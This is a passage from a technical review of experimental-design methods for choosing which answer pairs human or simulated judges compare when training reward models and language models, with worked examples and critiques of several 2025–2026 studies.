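Feng and colleagues prove that, for an idealised version of their method, the information matrix is proportional to the curvature of the training objective at the best policy. The comparisons are therefore most informative in the directions where errors worsen the objective most, which is also the aim of the V-criterion. Their bound on the loss in the objective grows with the number of parameters and requires an invertible information matrix. The matrix is not invertible for a language model with billions of parameters, because of the symmetries described earlier.

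The PILAF experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, trained on prompts from Anthropic's data, and the reward model Skywork-Reward-8B in place of human judges. In the second round of DPO, PILAF reached the final reward of the other methods with about 40 per cent less training and correspondingly fewer judgements. Its final reward was −9.80, compared with −10.16 when both answers came from the current model, and it stayed closer to the reference model. When training used new judgements at every step, the final rewards differed much less, at −4.88 and −4.96, though PILAF again stayed closer to the reference model. The same reward model supplied the judgements and measured the final reward, so these results do not show whether people would prefer PILAF's answers.

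Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, design queries that reveal one user's taste in images. The user sees four images and picks a favourite. If each image is equally likely to win, the information is the covariance of the four images' features, so the method favours sets whose features vary widely. It builds the image prompts word by word from a fixed vocabulary and uses the V-criterion to focus on the kinds of prompts the user will care about. The resulting optimization problem is convex, and the method provably converges to its best solution.

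The equal chances are an approximation. Schacht and colleagues replace each choice probability p with its average over a prior on the user's taste. With two images, that average is exactly one half, but the information depends on the average of p(1 − p). Suppose two images' rewards differ by 6 and either is equally likely to have the higher one. The average p is 0.5, so the approximation gives a factor of 0.25, but the true factor is 0.0025 whichever image has the higher reward. The approximation can therefore favour comparisons that are too easy to provide much information.

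GPT-4.1-mini played the user in ten styles. The model fitted to its choices on the designed queries predicted about 60 per cent of held-out choices, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Random queries did worse when there were few choices to learn from. The designed queries did about as well with 60 choices as with 300, so they saved effort mainly at the start, and something other than the number of choices limited their accuracy.

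### Pairs that are already decided

Zhao and Jun argue that the D- and G-criteria optimize the wrong quantity. To order answers correctly, a reward model only has to get the sign of each reward difference θ′z right. Once the confidence interval for that difference excludes zero, narrowing it further will not change the order.

Suppose the estimated difference is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.8 for another. The first interval runs from 1 to 5, which settles the order of that pair, but the second runs from −0.6 to 1, which leaves the order uncertain. The G-criterion depends only on the widths, so it favours the first pair. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule subtracts the size of the estimate from the half-width of the interval, which gives −1 for the first pair and 0.6 for the second, and queries the pair with the higher score, in this case the second.

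Including p(1 − p) in the D-criterion partly protects against this mistake, because that factor is small for a lopsided pair. Here it is 0.045 for the first pair and 0.248 for the second, which offsets nearly all of the first pair's larger variance, though the D-criterion still ranks the first pair slightly higher. Zhao and Jun's formula for the D-optimal method in their experiments includes this factor, which contradicts their statement that the method uses none of the labels it collects. If they left the factor out, they tested a weaker form of the D-criterion.

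For designs that divide the budget into shares λ, their objective is to minimise the largest value, over all pairs, of

√(z′H⁻¹z)/|θ′z|

where H is the information matrix for those shares. Without the denominator, this is the G-criterion. Suppose that each of d pairs informs a different parameter, and all the reward differences are 1 except one, which is ε. Settling a difference of size ε takes about 1/ε² judgements. A rule based on width alone spreads its purchases almost evenly, so it needs about d/ε² in total. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

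Their main theorem covers a more elaborate algorithm, which orders every pair correctly with high probability. Apart from constants and logarithms, the leading term in the number of judgements it needs is within a factor of about 1.2 of a lower bound for any method if reward differences are at most 2. The factor rises to about 19 if they can reach 5.

The leading term does not count all the judgements the algorithm needs. For 100 pairs, 15 features, reward differences of at most 1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula requires more than 6 million judgements for the warm-up phase alone. The algorithm also collects a second answer to every query from its main phase, because the confidence bound assumes that the choice of queries does not depend on earlier answers.

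Zhao and Jun tested a shortened version in simulations with 100 pairs and 15 features, starting with 75 warm-up judgements. It settled more pairs than random selection, the D-criterion and three other methods, at both 10,048 and 20,000 judgements. The larger total is an average of 200 judgements per pair.

One experiment tested the greedy rule on stored human choices from Anthropic's data, with a frozen Gemma 2 model supplying the features. Over 50 runs, the rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than the same five competing methods. The D-criterion did well early and then stalled, while always choosing the pair closest to a tie started slowly and nearly caught up. In another test, the resulting reward models each chose the best of eight new answers, and two larger reward models evaluated the choices. The greedy rule did best on average, but its lead over the D-criterion was small,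 and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

Zhao and Jun's objective counts every wrong order equally, which can waste money on trivial differences. Determining which of two answers is better takes about 10,000 times as many judgements when their rewards differ by 0.01 as when they differ by 1, and getting the order wrong loses only 0.01 of reward. Such a mistake would barely increase the loss that Scheid and colleagues bound, but that loss depends only on the answer ranked first, so it does not measure errors further down the list. Zhao and Jun do not show how accuracy in ordering pairs affects the language model that a company eventually trains.

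### Preferences that no reward can fit

All these methods assume that a single reward explains people's choices. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how far preferences can depart from this assumption. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of preferring one answer to another is the difference between their rewards. For any three answers A, B and C, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must therefore add up to zero. Wills and colleagues average the square of this sum over random triples and call the result the triangle-curl, which is zero exactly when some reward fits the preferences.

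The sum can differ from zero even when people rank the answers consistently. If A beats B 73 per cent of the time and B beats C 73 per cent of the time, both log-odds are 1, so A should beat C 88 per cent of the time. If A beats C only 73 per cent of the time, no reward fits all three results.

Pooling the judgements of people with different tastes can produce a cycle. Suppose a third of the judges rank three answers A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the rest C > A > B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting reward is the same for all three answers, so the model predicts an even split for every pair.

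Wills and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting excess loss that separates the contribution of the triangle-curl from the error due to the model's limited capacity. They also prove a lower bound proportional to the triangle-curl when preferences and rewards are suitably bounded. A larger network can remove only the error due to limited capacity.

More labels do not help either. In the cycle example, the confidence ellipsoid keeps shrinking around equal rewards, so the D-criterion keeps improving even though the problem remains. The company could detect the problem by asking several judges about all three pairs from the same triple and adding up the log-odds. This would use part of the budget to check the model, as the extra points in the middle of the straight-line design do.

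### Practice in real labelling

Random selection is both a baseline and common practice. According to Scheid and colleagues, the language model usually writes several answers to each prompt, and two are chosen at random for people to compare. They say typical datasets contain between 1,000 and 100,000 comparisons. Feng and colleagues report that the most common method in academic work is to draw both answers from the current model. A company that adopts one of these designs would usually replace a process that makes little attempt to choose informative pairs.

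The designs' budgets are set in number of queries, so comparing two legal opinions uses as much of the budget as comparing two jokes. The price-aware greedy methods described earlier can correct for this. When annotators differ in skill, the highest fee worth paying an expert depends on the pair being compared. In the earlier example, the expert is worth up to about eight times the novice's fee on the near-tie, but only about a fifth of it on the clear pair.

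Careless answers reduce the information in a comparison, especially when the rewards differ widely. If a judge answers at random one time in five, and the model allows for this, the loss is 36 per cent when the rewards are equal, 57 per cent when they differ by 2 and 98 per cent when they differ by 6. A surprising answer to an easy question is then probably a lapse, so it provides little information about the rewards. This favours close comparisons, provided that judges are no more careless when the choice is hard.

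None of the experiments above collected new judgements from people. Most replayed stored answers or simulated new ones. Simulated judges usually follow the model the method assumes, which may be why Dope's threefold saving is so much larger than the gains on stored human choices. Stored answers avoid that problem, but they rarely include a second opinion on the same pair. They also cannot show whether people slow down, lose interest or start guessing when nearly every question is a close call.
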